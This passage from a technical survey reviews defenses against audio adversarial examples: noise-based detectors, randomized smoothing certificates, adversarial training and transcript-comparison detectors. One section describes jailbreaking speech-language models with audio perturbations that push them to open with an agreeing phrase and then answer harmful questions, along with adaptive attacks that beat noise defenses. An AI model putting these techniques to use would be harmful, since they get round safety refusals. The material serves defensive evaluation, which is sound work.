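The detector in *Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples with Logit Noising* (Park, Ji and Kim, 2021) adds noise to the logits, the scores that the recognizer's network gives each character in each frame, rather than to the recording. It decodes the noisy logits and compares the result with the normal transcript. The network, which does most of the computation, runs only once.

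The method relies on a difference they observed in DeepSpeech. In ordinary speech, the top character often led the runner-up by a wide margin, up to about 10, while in adversarial examples the lead clustered around 4 to 6. They conjecture that the original speech remains in the recording and competes with the attacker's phrase.

Suppose the noise on each logit is Gaussian with standard deviation s. The noise on the difference between two logits then has standard deviation s√2, so a logit that starts g below the highest one exceeds it with probability Φ(−g / (s√2)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. At s = 3, this probability is about 12% for a gap of 5 and 0.9% for a gap of 10. The difference accumulates over a transcript, which spans many frames with many competing characters.

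Park and colleagues chose s = 3, averaged the character error rate over four noisy decodings, and flagged a recording when the average passed 60%. The detector made no mistakes on 500 Carlini-Wagner examples, 500 examples from a black-box attack, and the matching clean recordings. They also played 500 of Yakura and Sakuma's room-robust examples through a loudspeaker and recorded them with a phone. The detector missed seven of these recordings and falsely flagged three of 500 clean recordings played the same way. A detector that applied random filters missed 493 of the same adversarial recordings.

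The threshold may need retuning elsewhere. On the small set Park and colleagues used to choose the settings, s = 3 gave a false alarm rate of 3%, but s = 4 with its own best threshold gave 16%. That set also contained the same two main attacks as the test. For attacks hidden in songs, the paper reports a miss rate of 98.11% but describes detection as good, so the number is probably the detection rate.

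Park and colleagues left adaptive attacks to future work and predicted that the computation required would make them difficult. That seems doubtful, because adding noise to a logit does not block its gradient and the attacker doesn't need to simulate the noise. An attacker could use the Carlini-Wagner loss that stops rewarding a character once its logit is the largest, and change it to require a lead of, say, 15. The main drawback for the attacker would be a louder perturbation, but the published results aren't enough to estimate how much louder.

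### Randomized smoothing and its certificate

Both detectors rely on attacks leaving thin margins. Randomized smoothing can avoid that assumption because it comes with a proof of robustness to every attack below a certain size.

Start with a classifier f that assigns each recording one label from a fixed list. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f would give most often if it saw endless noisy copies of the recording:

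g(x) = the label k that maximizes P(f(x + η) = k)

Here η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, drawn independently for each sample. In practice, the defender classifies a finite number of noisy copies and takes a majority vote.

Let pA be the probability of the winning label and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no perturbation δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R can change the smoothed classifier's answer, where

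R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

and ‖δ‖₂ is the perturbation's total length (its L2 norm). A guarantee of this kind is called a certificate.

The proof rests on the fact that moving the center of a Gaussian a short distance can change the probability of any outcome only by a limited amount. If an outcome has probability p around x, its probability around x + δ is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ) and at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ‖δ‖₂/σ). In the worst case, the attack lowers pA as far as this allows and raises pB as far as this allows. The winning label still leads as long as

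Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ > Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖₂/σ

and solving for ‖δ‖₂ gives R. Nothing in the argument depends on how f works or how the attacker searches, so masked gradients cannot inflate the result.

For audio, however, the certified radius is tiny. With samples scaled from −1 to 1, σ = 0.01, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R is 0.005 × 2.56, or about 0.0128, since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. A four-second clip at 16 kHz has 64,000 samples, whose square root is 253. To stay within this radius, a perturbation spread evenly over the clip can change each sample by at most 0.0128 / 253, or about 1.7 in 16-bit units. The defender's noise has a standard deviation of 328 in the same units.

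A larger majority does not help much. If all 100,000 noisy copies received the same label, the defender could be 99.9% confident that pA is at least 0.99993, which would raise the radius to 3.8σ, or about 5 units per sample. Certifying a change of 100 units in every sample at pA = 0.9 would require σ = 0.6, and noise that strong would drown out the speech. The certified change per sample shrinks further for longer clips, because the same R has to cover more samples.

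The bound limits the perturbation's total energy rather than its peak, so it also covers a single click that changes one sample by up to 420 units. It is a worst case over every possible classifier with the same vote shares, so a real smoothed model may withstand much larger perturbations, but the certificate does not prove this.

### Why a transcript has no simple majority vote

A majority vote over noisy copies of the input works when there are ten possible answers and one of them comes up most of the time, but a speech recognizer can output any sentence. If it gets each word of a 20-word sentence right with probability 0.8 under noise, independently of the others, it gets the whole sentence right about once in 87 times. The other transcripts are mostly wrong in different ways, so no sentence comes close to a majority.

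In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, Olivier and Raj (2021) found that with noise 15 dB below the speech, 100 noisy copies of a recording typically produced 100 different transcripts, even from their most stable models. Reliably finding the most likely sentence would take thousands of passes through the model.

They considered two easy alternatives. One is to transcribe a single noisy copy and hope that the transcript is close, as Żelasko and colleagues did. The other is to average the logits over many noisy copies and decode once. But adversarial examples can have very large logits, so a few badly affected copies might outweigh the rest in the average. A vote counts each copy once, however confident the model is.

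### Sequential smoothing with ROVER

Olivier and Raj vote on words instead of sentences, using ROVER (Recognizer Output Voting Error Reduction). The US standards institute NIST introduced it in 1997 to combine transcripts from different recognizers. ROVER uses word timings to align the transcripts one at a time into a chain of positions, each with a set of candidates that can be words or silence. It then picks the most frequent candidate at each position.

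Suppose the transcripts of three noisy copies are "open a front door", "open the font door" and "open the front floor". Each has a different wrong word, so a word-by-word vote returns the correct sentence, "open the front door".

The recognizer also has to transcribe audio with the added noise, and Olivier and Raj tried two ways to improve its accuracy. They fine-tuned DeepSpeech 2 for one pass through the training data, with noise at the same σ that the defense uses. For models that a defender can't retrain, they used a speech enhancement filter from 1996, which estimates the signal-to-noise ratio and reduces the noise accordingly. The filter worked better than a neural enhancer, probably because the neural enhancer was trained on real-world noise.

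The table gives word error rates in percent on LibriSpeech with no attack. "Noise training" refers to the fine-tuning.

| System | No noise | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 2, one transcript | 9.7 | 27 | 63 |
| Majority vote over 100 | – | 27 | 69 |
| Averaged logits over 100 | – | 25 | 62 |
| ROVER over 16 | – | 20 | 50 |
| Enhancement, one transcript | – | 17 | 33 |
| Enhancement and ROVER over 16 | – | 14 | 26 |
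| Noise training, one transcript | – | 11 | 16 |
| Noise training and ROVER over 16 | – | 9 | 12 |
| Transformer, one transcript | 5.7 | 12 | 35 |
| Transformer with enhancement and ROVER over 16 | – | 8.1 | 15 |

Sentence-level voting did not help, as expected. Noise training accounted for most of the improvement, and combining it with ROVER brought the error rate at σ = 0.01 back to that of the undefended model. Using 32 transcripts instead of 16 did not improve the results, and ROVER's running time grows faster than the number of transcripts, so using more than about 50 is impractical.

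### What the adaptive attacks achieved

Olivier and Raj attacked the first 100 test recordings with full knowledge of the defense. They averaged gradients over 16 noise draws (EOT) and treated the enhancement filter as the identity on the backward pass (BPDA). They used an untargeted PGD attack with 50 steps to cause as many errors as possible within a fixed signal-to-noise ratio (a higher SNR means a quieter attack). They also used a targeted Carlini-Wagner attack, with no limit on loudness, to find the quietest perturbation that produced one of three preset sentences.

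The table shows DeepSpeech 2's word error rates, in percent, measured against the true text. The last column gives the SNR that the targeted attack needed.

| Defense | Clean | PGD, 35 dB | PGD, 25 dB | PGD, 15 dB | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 63 | 100 | 100 | 27 dB |
| MP3 compression | 9 | 59 | 79 | 100 | 16 dB |
| Noise training only, σ = 0.01 | 12 | 50 | 82 | 100 | 19 dB |
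| Noise training and smoothing, σ = 0.01 | 11 | 30 | 57 | 100 | 14 dB |
| The same with ROVER | 9 | 31 | 59 | 100 | 14 dB |
| Enhancement, smoothing and ROVER, σ = 0.01 | 20 | 34 | 60 | 92 | 10 dB |
| Noise training only, σ = 0.02 | 13 | 46 | 83 | 100 | 15 dB |
| Noise training, smoothing and ROVER, σ = 0.02 | 14 | 34 | 60 | 100 | 8 dB |
| Enhancement, smoothing and ROVER, σ = 0.02 | 36 | 40 | 56 | 83 | 5 dB |

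Clean error rates differ from those in the previous table partly because the sample is smaller. The paper is also inconsistent about the rate for the noise-trained defense at σ = 0.01, giving 11% in one place and 9% in another.

The targeted attack still made the smoothed models transcribe its chosen phrase, with only 4% to 13% of the words wrong. But at σ = 0.02, the noise-trained defense forced the attack to be 19 dB louder, a ninefold increase in amplitude. Noise training alone, with no noise added at inference, produced 12 of the 19 dB. At σ = 0.01, the full defense forced the targeted attack to be only 2 dB louder than MP3 compression did. It was much better than MP3 against quiet untargeted attacks, with an error rate of 31% at 35 dB, compared with 59% for MP3.

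ROVER makes transcripts of ordinary audio more accurate but hardly changes the results under attack. This is expected, because a perturbation that corrupts the transcripts of most noisy copies also corrupts the vote.

Enhancement appears to give more protection than noise training at the same σ, but the extra 3 or 4 dB may come from the attack treating the filter as the identity, as happened with neural codecs. Averaging over noise draws mattered less, raising the error rate at 35 dB from 29% to 34% in a separate comparison. Olivier and Raj do not report results for more draws or a longer PGD search.

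For untargeted attacks, the table does not support the paper's conclusion that the defense withstands all attacks with inaudible noise. The paper describes perturbations above 20 to 25 dB as hard to hear, yet at 25 dB, every smoothed version in the table gets more than half of the words wrong. The paper reports no listening test.

### A certificate for word error rate

The original certificate needs a fixed set of labels. Olivier and Raj get around this by asking a yes-or-no question about each transcript: is its word error rate against a reference sentence s below some limit k? If a noisy copy of the recording passes with probability p > 0.5, then for every perturbation with ‖δ‖₂ < R, a noisy copy of the attacked recording also passes with probability above 0.5, where

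R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(1 − p)) = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

The reference can be the transcript that ROVER produced, so the defender doesn't need to know what the person really said.

They never computed such a certificate because estimating p with enough confidence takes tens of thousands of passes per recording, which was too slow for a large recognizer on their hardware. Their results under attack are therefore measurements without a proven guarantee. For p = 0.9 and σ = 0.01, the certified radius would again be about 1.7 units per sample in a four-second clip. By their estimate, speech is 10 to 14 dB stronger than the smaller of their two noise levels, so even the 35 dB attack changes samples by about 20 units on average, well beyond that radius.

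A certificate with k = 0.25 would also allow some dangerous errors, such as dropping "not" from "Do not unlock the door", which gives a word error rate of 20%. The guarantee applies to the transcripts of single noisy copies, not to the sentence that ROVER assembles from 16 of them.

Olivier and Raj note that center smoothing may give a tighter bound. Kumar and Goldstein proposed this method in 2021 for models whose outputs have a measurable distance between them. Speaker recognition suits the original certificate better, because the output can be one name from a fixed list.

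### Noise defenses for speech-language models

A speech-language model is a large language model with an audio encoder that lets it answer spoken questions directly. The attacker usually wants a jailbreak, which is an answer to a harmful question that the model would normally refuse. The standard target output is an opening phrase of agreement, because a model that starts by agreeing tends to go on to answer the question.

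*SpeechGuard* (Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues, 2024) attacked four such models with PGD for up to 100 steps, using 180 harmful questions recorded at two sampling rates. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, with perturbations 60 dB or more below the speech. The defense added white noise to the recording and ran the model once, without taking a vote over several runs. Noise at 60 dB below the speech cut the success rate to between 3% and 8%, and noise at 24 dB below cut it to 2.5% or less.

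Those attacks ignored the defense and stopped at the first harmful answer, so they succeeded by only a small margin. Against one model with noise at 24 dB, an adaptive attack succeeded 68% of the time. Its perturbations averaged only 10 dB below the speech, compared with 60 dB for the attack on the undefended model. This 50 dB increase in perturbation level is far larger than any Olivier and Raj measured.

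The adaptive attack's result probably overstates what an attacker needs. The attack used a step ten times larger, which makes the perturbation 20 dB louder for the same number of steps. It had no penalty for loudness and did not try to shrink the perturbation after succeeding. Peri and colleagues mention no averaging over noise draws, and they concede that an attacker with more than 100 steps might succeed more often. A better attack could therefore be quieter and more reliable.

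The noise also made the models less helpful. On 100 harmless questions, noise at 30 dB lowered the share of helpful answers from 81% to 69% in the best model and from 42% to 30% in the weakest. The paper does not report helpfulness at 24 dB, the level used in the adaptive test.

Noise can also cause the failure it is supposed to prevent. On the public model SpeechGPT, random noise produced at least one harmful answer in three tries for 20% to 22% of the questions that the model had handled safely. Adversarial perturbations transferred from other models produced harmful answers for only 6% to 10%, though with a single try each.

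*SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025) measured how far Qwen2-Audio's chat score, an automatic rating from 1 to 10, fell under stronger noise.

| Defense | Word error rate, clean speech | Word error rate, harder speech | Chat score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.64% | 5.25% | 6.77 |
| White noise, 5/255 | 7.25% | 21.30% | 5.96 |
| White noise, 15/255 | 15.56% | 40.64% | 5.47 |
| White noise, 25/255 | 27.88% | 58.10% | 5.25 |
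| Denoiser | 3.40% | 6.80% | 6.28 |
| Patching 5% of language-model neurons | 3.15% | 5.89% | 6.80 |

The last row shows their own alternative, activation patching. It finds the neurons whose activity the perturbation changes most and replaces their values with those from a cleaner version of the recording. They report that it stops up to 99% of jailbreaks with almost no loss in quality.

The safety and quality results behind that claim come from different conditions. Djanibekov and colleagues took the replacement values from the original, unattacked recording when they measured safety, but from a denoised copy when they measured quality. A real defender would not have the original recording. The jailbreaks also came from attacks on the undefended model, although the paper describes the attacker as highly capable. An adaptive attack would have to send gradients through the patching and the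 denoiser. The safety test searches for phrases of agreement, so it can count a meaningless answer as safe.

*SmoothGuard* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adapts voting to free text. It runs the model on the original input and nine noisy copies, converts each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, and splits the vectors into two clusters. It then returns the answer nearest the center of the larger cluster. This method can handle answers with the same meaning but different wording, which ROVER cannot do.

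Su and colleagues describe the method for images and audio but tested it only on images, where it lowered the jailbreak rate from 41% to 24% on one model and from 3.5% to 1.8% on another. The adversarial images came from attacks on the undefended models, and they report no adaptive attack. An attacker who optimized over noisy copies would try to make the harmful answers the larger cluster, because the system chooses its answer from that cluster.

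## Adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a recognizer to transcribe adversarial examples correctly, using examples the developer generates against the model throughout training. The finished model needs no extra processing of the recording, so an attacker can usually compute exact gradients without BPDA or EOT.

### The min-max objective

Madry and colleagues set out the standard form for image classifiers in 2018. For a recognizer f with weights θ, the developer solves

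minimize over θ: E[ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over all δ with max |δᵢ| ≤ ε ]

where x is a training recording, y is its correct transcript, L is the training loss and E is the average over the training data. The inner maximization is an untargeted attack, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on the attacked audio.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a neural network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). Each step moves every sample by α in the direction that raises the loss, then clips the perturbation to the bound:

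δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f_θ(x + δ), y)), −ε, ε)

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step with α = ε. One step of training goes like this:

1. Draw a small batch of recordings and transcripts.
2. Keep the weights fixed and run the attack on each recording, for example with ten PGD steps.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked recordings against the correct transcripts.
4. Keep the perturbations fixed and update the weights to lower that loss, often together with the loss on the clean recordings.
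5. Discard the perturbations and attack the updated model on the next batch.

Adversarial training generates new adversarial examples against the current model throughout training, rather than adding a fixed set to the data. Each update changes the model's weak points, so examples made against the original weights soon stop representing the worst case. A model trained on a fixed set can learn to resist every example in it and still fail against a new attack.

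For a small ε, the inner maximum is approximately

L(f(x), y) + ε · Σ |∂L/∂xᵢ|

Adversarial training penalizes the model's total sensitivity to its input. If the changes are instead random, +ε or −ε for each sample, their effects on the loss mostly cancel out. Their typical combined effect is smaller than that of adversarial changes of the same size by a factor of up to √n for n samples, or up to 253 for a four-second clip at 16 kHz. Noise augmentation therefore usually raises the loss much less than adversarial training at the same peak level.

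PGD finds a bad perturbation, not necessarily the worst one, so the result comes with no certificate.

### One-step attacks and noisy speech

In *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition*, Sun, Yeh and colleagues (2018) used FGSM to make recognizers more robust to noise. They updated a convolutional network on each batch, perturbed the batch's spectral features with FGSM, and updated the network again on the perturbed features. This produced new adversarial examples for every batch, but they were weak because FGSM takes only one step.

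The table gives word error rates in percent on Aurora-4, a test set of read newspaper text. The baseline model had already been trained on noisy speech. In teacher-student training, the model receives noisy recordings and learns to match the output of a teacher model that receives the clean versions.

| Training | Clean | Noise | Other microphone | Noise and other microphone | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
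| Baseline | 3.21 | 6.08 | 6.41 | 18.11 | 11.05 |
| With FGSM examples | 3.51 | 5.84 | 5.79 | 14.75 | 9.49 |
| Teacher-student | 2.86 | 5.49 | 5.25 | 15.80 | 9.70 |
| Teacher-student with FGSM examples | 3.08 | 5.42 | 4.89 | 13.09 | 8.50 |
| Teacher-student with random signs | 3.62 | 5.69 | 5.60 | 14.89 | 9.48 |

Training on FGSM examples helped most in the hardest condition and slightly hurt recognition of clean speech. Replacing the gradient's signs with random ones removed most of the benefit, so the direction of the perturbation mattered, not just the extra data. The gains were smaller on CHiME-4, which includes speech recorded in buses, cafes and streets. The error rate on its real recordings fell from 30.55% to 28.82%.

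These results are not evidence of security, because Sun and colleagues did not attack the finished models and chose ε by its effect on ordinary speech. Similarly, the 2021 survey *Deep Spoken Keyword Spotting* describes retraining on FGSM examples as data augmentation that sharply reduced false alarms and missed keywords.

### Keyword classifiers

Multi-step training works well for models that recognize only single commands. In *VIC-KD*, Guimarães, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) trained four such models with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that rewards correct answers on clean audio and similar outputs on clean and attacked audio. They tested the models with AutoAttack, here a combination of three gradient-based attacks, at ε = 0.0015, or about 49 in 16-bit units. The table gives accuracy in percent on 35 commands.

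| Model | Parameters | Ordinary training, clean | Ordinary training, attacked | TRADES, clean | TRADES, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 94.4 million | 97.53 | 2.68 | 95.77 | 90.63 |
| WavLM | 94.4 million | 97.42 | 0.64 | 97.20 | 93.26 |
| XVector | 80,400 | 94.54 | 1.36 | 93.56 | 78.27 |
| TC-ResNet | 67,700 | 93.53 | 0.09 | 92.95 | 77.30 |

The training lowered accuracy on clean audio by less than two points. The larger models were much more robust, though they had also been pretrained on large amounts of speech, so size may not be the only reason.

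Guimarães and colleagues wanted robust models small enough for a household device. Training a small model to copy a robust large one gave only 4% to 7% accuracy under attack on a 12-class version of the task. The small model needed adversarial training itself, so their method trains it against a ten-step attack at the same ε and also aligns its internal representation with the large model's. This raised XVector's accuracy under attack on the 12-class task from 80% to 86%, but took four times as long to train as a rival method.

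### A full recognizer

In *MIXPGD*, Huq, Zhang and Hu (2023) trained a recognizer on LibriSpeech with several kinds of attack. Feature scattering perturbs the audio to increase the distance between the model's outputs on perturbed and clean audio, without using the transcript. Their method, mixPGD, maximizes the sum of that distance and the CTC loss. The table gives word error rates in percent. The last column shows results for attacks made on a different recognizer.

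| Training | Clean | White-box, 1 step | White-box, 100 steps | Transferred, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.8 | 48.7 | 75.6 | 46.4 |
| FGSM | 33.7 | 40.2 | 40.5 | 34.1 |
| PGD | 33.2 | 39.2 | 41.0 | 33.3 |
| Feature scattering | 30.0 | 39.1 | 47.6 | 58.7 |
| mixPGD | 29.0 | 35.1 | 35.4 | 29.4 |

MixPGD gave the best results, with almost no loss on clean speech, but ε was only 0.00004. If the bound applies to samples that run from −1 to 1, that ε is about 1.3 in 16-bit units, less than a thirtieth of the bound for the keyword classifiers. The recognizer was also weak to begin with, getting more than a quarter of the words wrong on clean audiobooks.

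The training perturbations may have been larger than the test ones, because the published algorithm starts each attack from random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 times ε and shows no step that clips the result. Huq and colleagues do not state how many attack steps they used in training.

A white-box test alone can make a defense look stronger than it is. Feature scattering's error rate was 11 points higher under transferred attacks than under the 100-step white-box attack, a sign of masked gradients. MixPGD's error rate was lower under transferred attacks than under white-box attacks, as expected when gradients aren't masked, and a longer white-box search barely raised it.

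### Why recognizers are harder to train

A spoken sentence is longer than a command, so the attacker has more audio samples to change, and their small effects can add up to a larger loss. The attack used in training also has to work through many time steps at once, which, as Abdullah and colleagues point out, complicates the optimization. If that attack is weak as a result, the defender's model learns to resist only weak attacks.

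Whisper adds another problem because it predicts each token from a vocabulary of more than 50,000, using the tokens it has already produced. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that sent it into repetition loops or made it produce fluent text unrelated to the recording. Whisper transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a train arriving ten minutes late as a subtitle credit and thanks for watching. The errors in CTC models were more localized. Whisper's usual training loss scores each token as if all the previous ones were correct, so it does not directly measure this kind of compounding error.

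The measured success of a defense against a targeted attack also depends on whether the recognizer's output is compared with the attacker's phrase or the true text. Suppose the speaker says "turn off the lights", the attacker wants "open the front door", and the recognizer outputs "burn of the nights". The word error rate is 100% against the attacker's phrase, a complete success for the defense, but 75% against the true text, because three of the four words are wrong. *Hear No Evil* (2022), which trains a recognizer on several tasks at once to make it more robust, mainly reports the error rate against the attacker's phrase, though it found equivalent trends against the true text. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition using Joint Adversarial Fine-tuning* (2022), which fine-tunes a denoiser on adversarial audio, defines both measures.

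Neither Huq and colleagues nor Nafez and colleagues measured how loud a targeted attack would have to be to succeed against their models, so their results can't be compared with the 12 dB that Olivier and Raj gained from training on random noise.

Each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the model. Nafez and colleagues timed training with ten attack steps on about 30 hours of Polish speech, using one RTX 4090 graphics card. The table gives the hours needed for one full pass through the data.

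| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning | TransferBreaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 0.42 | 2.91 | 5.20 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.80 |

Adversarial fine-tuning took about seven times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. At that speed, one pass through 1,000 hours of speech would take Whisper-medium about four days. An attacker can also run many more than ten steps on one recording.

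### TransferBreaker and the public base model

Many organizations fine-tune a public speech recognizer such as Whisper and keep the fine-tuned weights private. TransferBreaker defends such a model against an attacker who has the public base model but cannot query the private one. The attacker makes a perturbation that causes errors on the base model and hopes it also works on the private one.

Untargeted attacks built on a base model usually also work on models fine-tuned from it. Across four models and three languages, these attacks raised the average word error rate of ordinary fine-tuned models from 16.4% to 92.6%. Fine-tuning on 1,000 hours of Polish parliamentary speech still left the error rate under attack at about 82%. Abdullah and colleagues had found almost no transfer between separately trained recognizers, but a fine-tuned model starts from the base model's weights, and causing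 errors is easier than making the recognizer output a chosen phrase.

TransferBreaker changes fine-tuning in three ways:

- **Attacks on the base model.** Some training perturbations come from attacks on the frozen public model, because the attacker will use that model.
- **Attacks on both models.** Others come from an attack called HybridGrad, which adds the gradients of the public and private models. The private model's weight rises from 5% to 50% over the ten steps.
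- **A penalty on the encoder.** The encoder's output on attacked audio must stay close to the public model's output on the clean recording.

Each update uses one of the two kinds of perturbation, chosen by coin flip. Using both at every update instead lowered Whisper-medium's error rate under attack by only 0.4 points and nearly doubled the training time.

Training only on attacks against the frozen model is close to training on a fixed set of strong adversarial examples, because the model under attack never changes. Nafez and colleagues tested this frozen-only version separately. They also tested two stronger attackers, one that knows the defense and uses it to train a surrogate model on other public speech, and one that has white-box access to the private model.

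The table shows their word error rates, in percent, averaged over Whisper-medium and wav2vec 2.0 in Polish and Portuguese. All attacks kept the perturbation at least 27 dB below the speech. For a recording with an average (root-mean-square) amplitude of 1,000, this allows a change of about 45 per sample.

| Attack | Ordinary fine-tuning | Standard adversarial fine-tuning | Frozen-model attacks only | TransferBreaker |
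|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 18.2 | 16.1 | 17.0 |
| Made on the public model | 91.6 | 40.6 | 24.7 | 25.9 |
| Made on a surrogate | – | – | 57.8 | 44.6 |
| White-box | – | 57.6 | 65.6 | 57.8 |

Frozen-model training was the best defense against the exact attack used in training, but its error rate more than doubled when the attacker trained a surrogate. One would expect this weakness from fixed examples, even strong ones. HybridGrad accounts for most of TransferBreaker's improvement against the surrogate because it keeps attacking the model as the model changes.

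TransferBreaker fails against a white-box attacker, getting more than half of the words wrong, about the same as standard adversarial fine-tuning. The true error rate may well be higher, because the test used only one attack, with 50 steps. Against attacks crafted on surrogate models, TransferBreaker's advantage is also small. Its error rate averaged 43.1% over six combinations of model and language, compared with 45.0% for standard adversarial fine-tuning, and the paper gives no error bars.

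TransferBreaker is therefore useful mainly when the private weights stay secret and the attacker does little more than use the public model. In that setting, it also beat a diffusion purifier placed in front of an ordinary fine-tuned Whisper-medium. On Polish, the purifier left an error rate of 52% under attack and raised the error rate on clean audio to 23%, compared with 24% and 12% for TransferBreaker.

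### Louder and different attacks

*Towards stable AI systems for Evaluating Arabic Pronunciations* (2025), which applies PGD training to speech models, calls it a common finding that robustness to PGD carries over to a broad range of perturbations. The keyword results support this for stronger searches within the same bound. However, Wu and colleagues' adversarially trained digit classifier lost accuracy when the attack ran for longer.

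In *Adversarially Training for Audio Classifiers*, Alfonso Sallo, Esmaeilpour and Cardinal (2020) tested other norms and larger perturbations. They trained six networks on environmental sounds such as sirens and dog barks, using one-step FGSM because they considered that stronger attacks required too much computation for training. They then tested the networks against six attacks, including some that limit the perturbation's total length and one that limits how many values it changes.

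When the perturbation's total length was capped, the attacks' average success score was 49% to 59%. Without the cap, it passed 90% for every network. The attacker needed only 1.4 to 2.9 times as much perturbation as against the undefended networks, or about 3 to 9 dB more. These figures are for spectrograms, so they don't convert directly into loudness. Adversarial training also lowered clean accuracy by 7 to 29 points. Because the scores are averaged across attacks, it is unclear which norms the training covered.

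TransferBreaker trained at a signal-to-noise ratio of 22 dB, a larger perturbation than in the main tests. Nafez and colleagues report that it stayed robust at ratios as low as 17 dB, though only against attacks made on the public model. Adding random shifts, stretches and filters during the attack's search raised the error rate modestly, by 1.4 to 3.2 points in all six combinations of model and language. The training also helped with ordinary distortion, as adversarial training had for Sun and colleagues. Mobile-telephone compression raised wav2vec 2.0's error rate on Polish from 12.2% to 29.1% after ordinary fine-tuning, but only from 16.8% to 25.1% with TransferBreaker.

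An opponent can also adapt after the model is trained. In *aaeCAPTCHA*, the bot uses adversarial training to read audio that the website has perturbed. PGD training with the website's attack settings helped all five recognizers tested, and adversarial training worked better for the bot than compression or filtering. *aaeCAPTCHA* then studied how the website could respond by updating its audio, which added some minor distortion.

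Other attacks fall outside the bound. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* tests adversarially trained recognizers with voice conversion, which regenerates the speech but keeps the words. It also describes universal prefixes, short sounds an attacker can place before any recording to make Whisper output nothing. Training on small changes to each sample doesn't directly expose a model to either attack.

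## Comparing transcripts before and after a transformation

Unlike adversarial training, a detector can leave the recognizer unchanged. It transcribes the recording x, applies a transformation g such as compression or filtering, transcribes g(x), and rejects the recording if the two transcripts differ too much. Ordinary speech should keep roughly the same transcript after a mild transformation, while an adversarial example with a thin margin should not. Detecting an attack this way is easier than repairing the audio, because the defender only has to notice that the transcript changed, not recover the true words.

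### Six transformations and a vote

In *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples*, Rajaratnam, Shah and Kalita (2018) tested a detector that flagged a recording whenever a transformation changed the label it received from a classifier of single spoken words. They used a genetic algorithm to make 1,800 adversarial examples, 20 for each pairing of a spoken word with a different target word, and compared them with 1,800 ordinary recordings.

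| Transformation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 93.7% | 70.7% |
| AAC compression | 95.0% | 81.2% |
| Opus compression | 94.5% | 81.8% |
| Speex compression | 93.7% | 88.5% |
| Band-pass filter | 97.3% | 40.6% |
| Panning between channels and lengthening by 1% | 95.8% | 82.4% |

The detector that used Speex, a speech codec built on a model of the vocal tract, caught the most attacks. On half of the data, combining all six detectors and flagging a recording when at least two of them detected an attack gave 93.5% precision and 91.2% recall. Requiring three detections raised precision to 96.1% and lowered recall to 88.1%.

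The two-vote rule falsely flagged about 57 of 900 ordinary recordings. The classifier labeled only 40% of these flagged recordings correctly, compared with 93% of the ordinary recordings that passed. Many of the false alarms therefore rejected commands that the classifier would have mislabeled anyway.

The attacks that escaped detection had more of their perturbation at low frequencies, where most speech energy lies. Rajaratnam and colleagues infer that an attacker could evade the ensemble by concentrating the perturbation there. They did not run an adaptive attack, but they note that adaptive attacks had already beaten ensembles of weak defenses for images.

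### WaveGuard's five transformations

Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, extended the comparison to whole sentences. Their detector allows some disagreement between the transcripts:

reject x if CER(f(x), f(g(x))) > threshold

Here f is the recognizer, and the CER divides the number of edits by the length of the longer transcript. In one example, an attack made the recognizer Lingvo transcribe "this is no place for you" as "hey google". After rounding, Lingvo produced the correct sentence. The two transcripts have 24 and 10 characters, so at least 14 edits separate them and the CER is at least 0.58, above the threshold of 0.26 for rounding on Lingvo.

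Three of the transformations are simple:

- **Rounding** keeps 6 bits per sample, or 64 levels. If the levels are evenly spaced, the step is 1,024 in 16-bit units.
- **Resampling** reduces the recording to 6 kHz and interpolates back to 16 kHz, which removes everything above 3,000 Hz.
- **Filtering** finds the average frequency of each frame, weighted by magnitude, and takes the median over all frames. It then turns down sound above 1.5 times that median and below a tenth of it. For a median of 1,500 Hz, it weakens everything above 2,250 Hz and below 150 Hz.

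The other two rebuild the recording from a compact description of speech. Mel extraction and inversion works as follows:

1. A Fourier transform gives the magnitude and phase of each frequency in short overlapping windows.
2. The defense discards the phases, merges the magnitudes into 80 mel bands and takes logarithms.
3. To go back, it undoes the logarithms and estimates the full set of magnitudes with an approximate inverse of the merging step. Fine detail within each band does not come back.
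4. It estimates new phases, for example with the Griffin-Lim algorithm. This starts from random phases, builds a waveform, measures the phases of that waveform, combines them with the estimated magnitudes, and repeats.
5. An inverse Fourier transform produces the new recording.

Hussain and colleagues found that the estimates in steps 3 and 4 distort the audio enough to change the features DeepSpeech computes from it. A perturbation therefore does not pass through unchanged, even though DeepSpeech also uses mel features.

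Linear predictive coding (LPC) treats speech as a source, the vocal cords, passing through a filter, the vocal tract. It assumes that each sample is a weighted sum of the p samples before it, plus the source signal e:

x(n) = a₁·x(n − 1) + a₂·x(n − 2) + … + aₚ·x(n − p) + e(n)

WaveGuard uses p = 20 and these steps:

1. Cut the recording into windows of 25 milliseconds, or 400 samples, each overlapping the next by half.
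2. In each window, find the 20 weights that predict the samples with the smallest squared error. This is an ordinary linear regression.
3. Discard the actual source signal, which carries the pitch of the voice.
4. Generate random noise and use it as the source in the formula, so that the 20 weights shape it into new speech.
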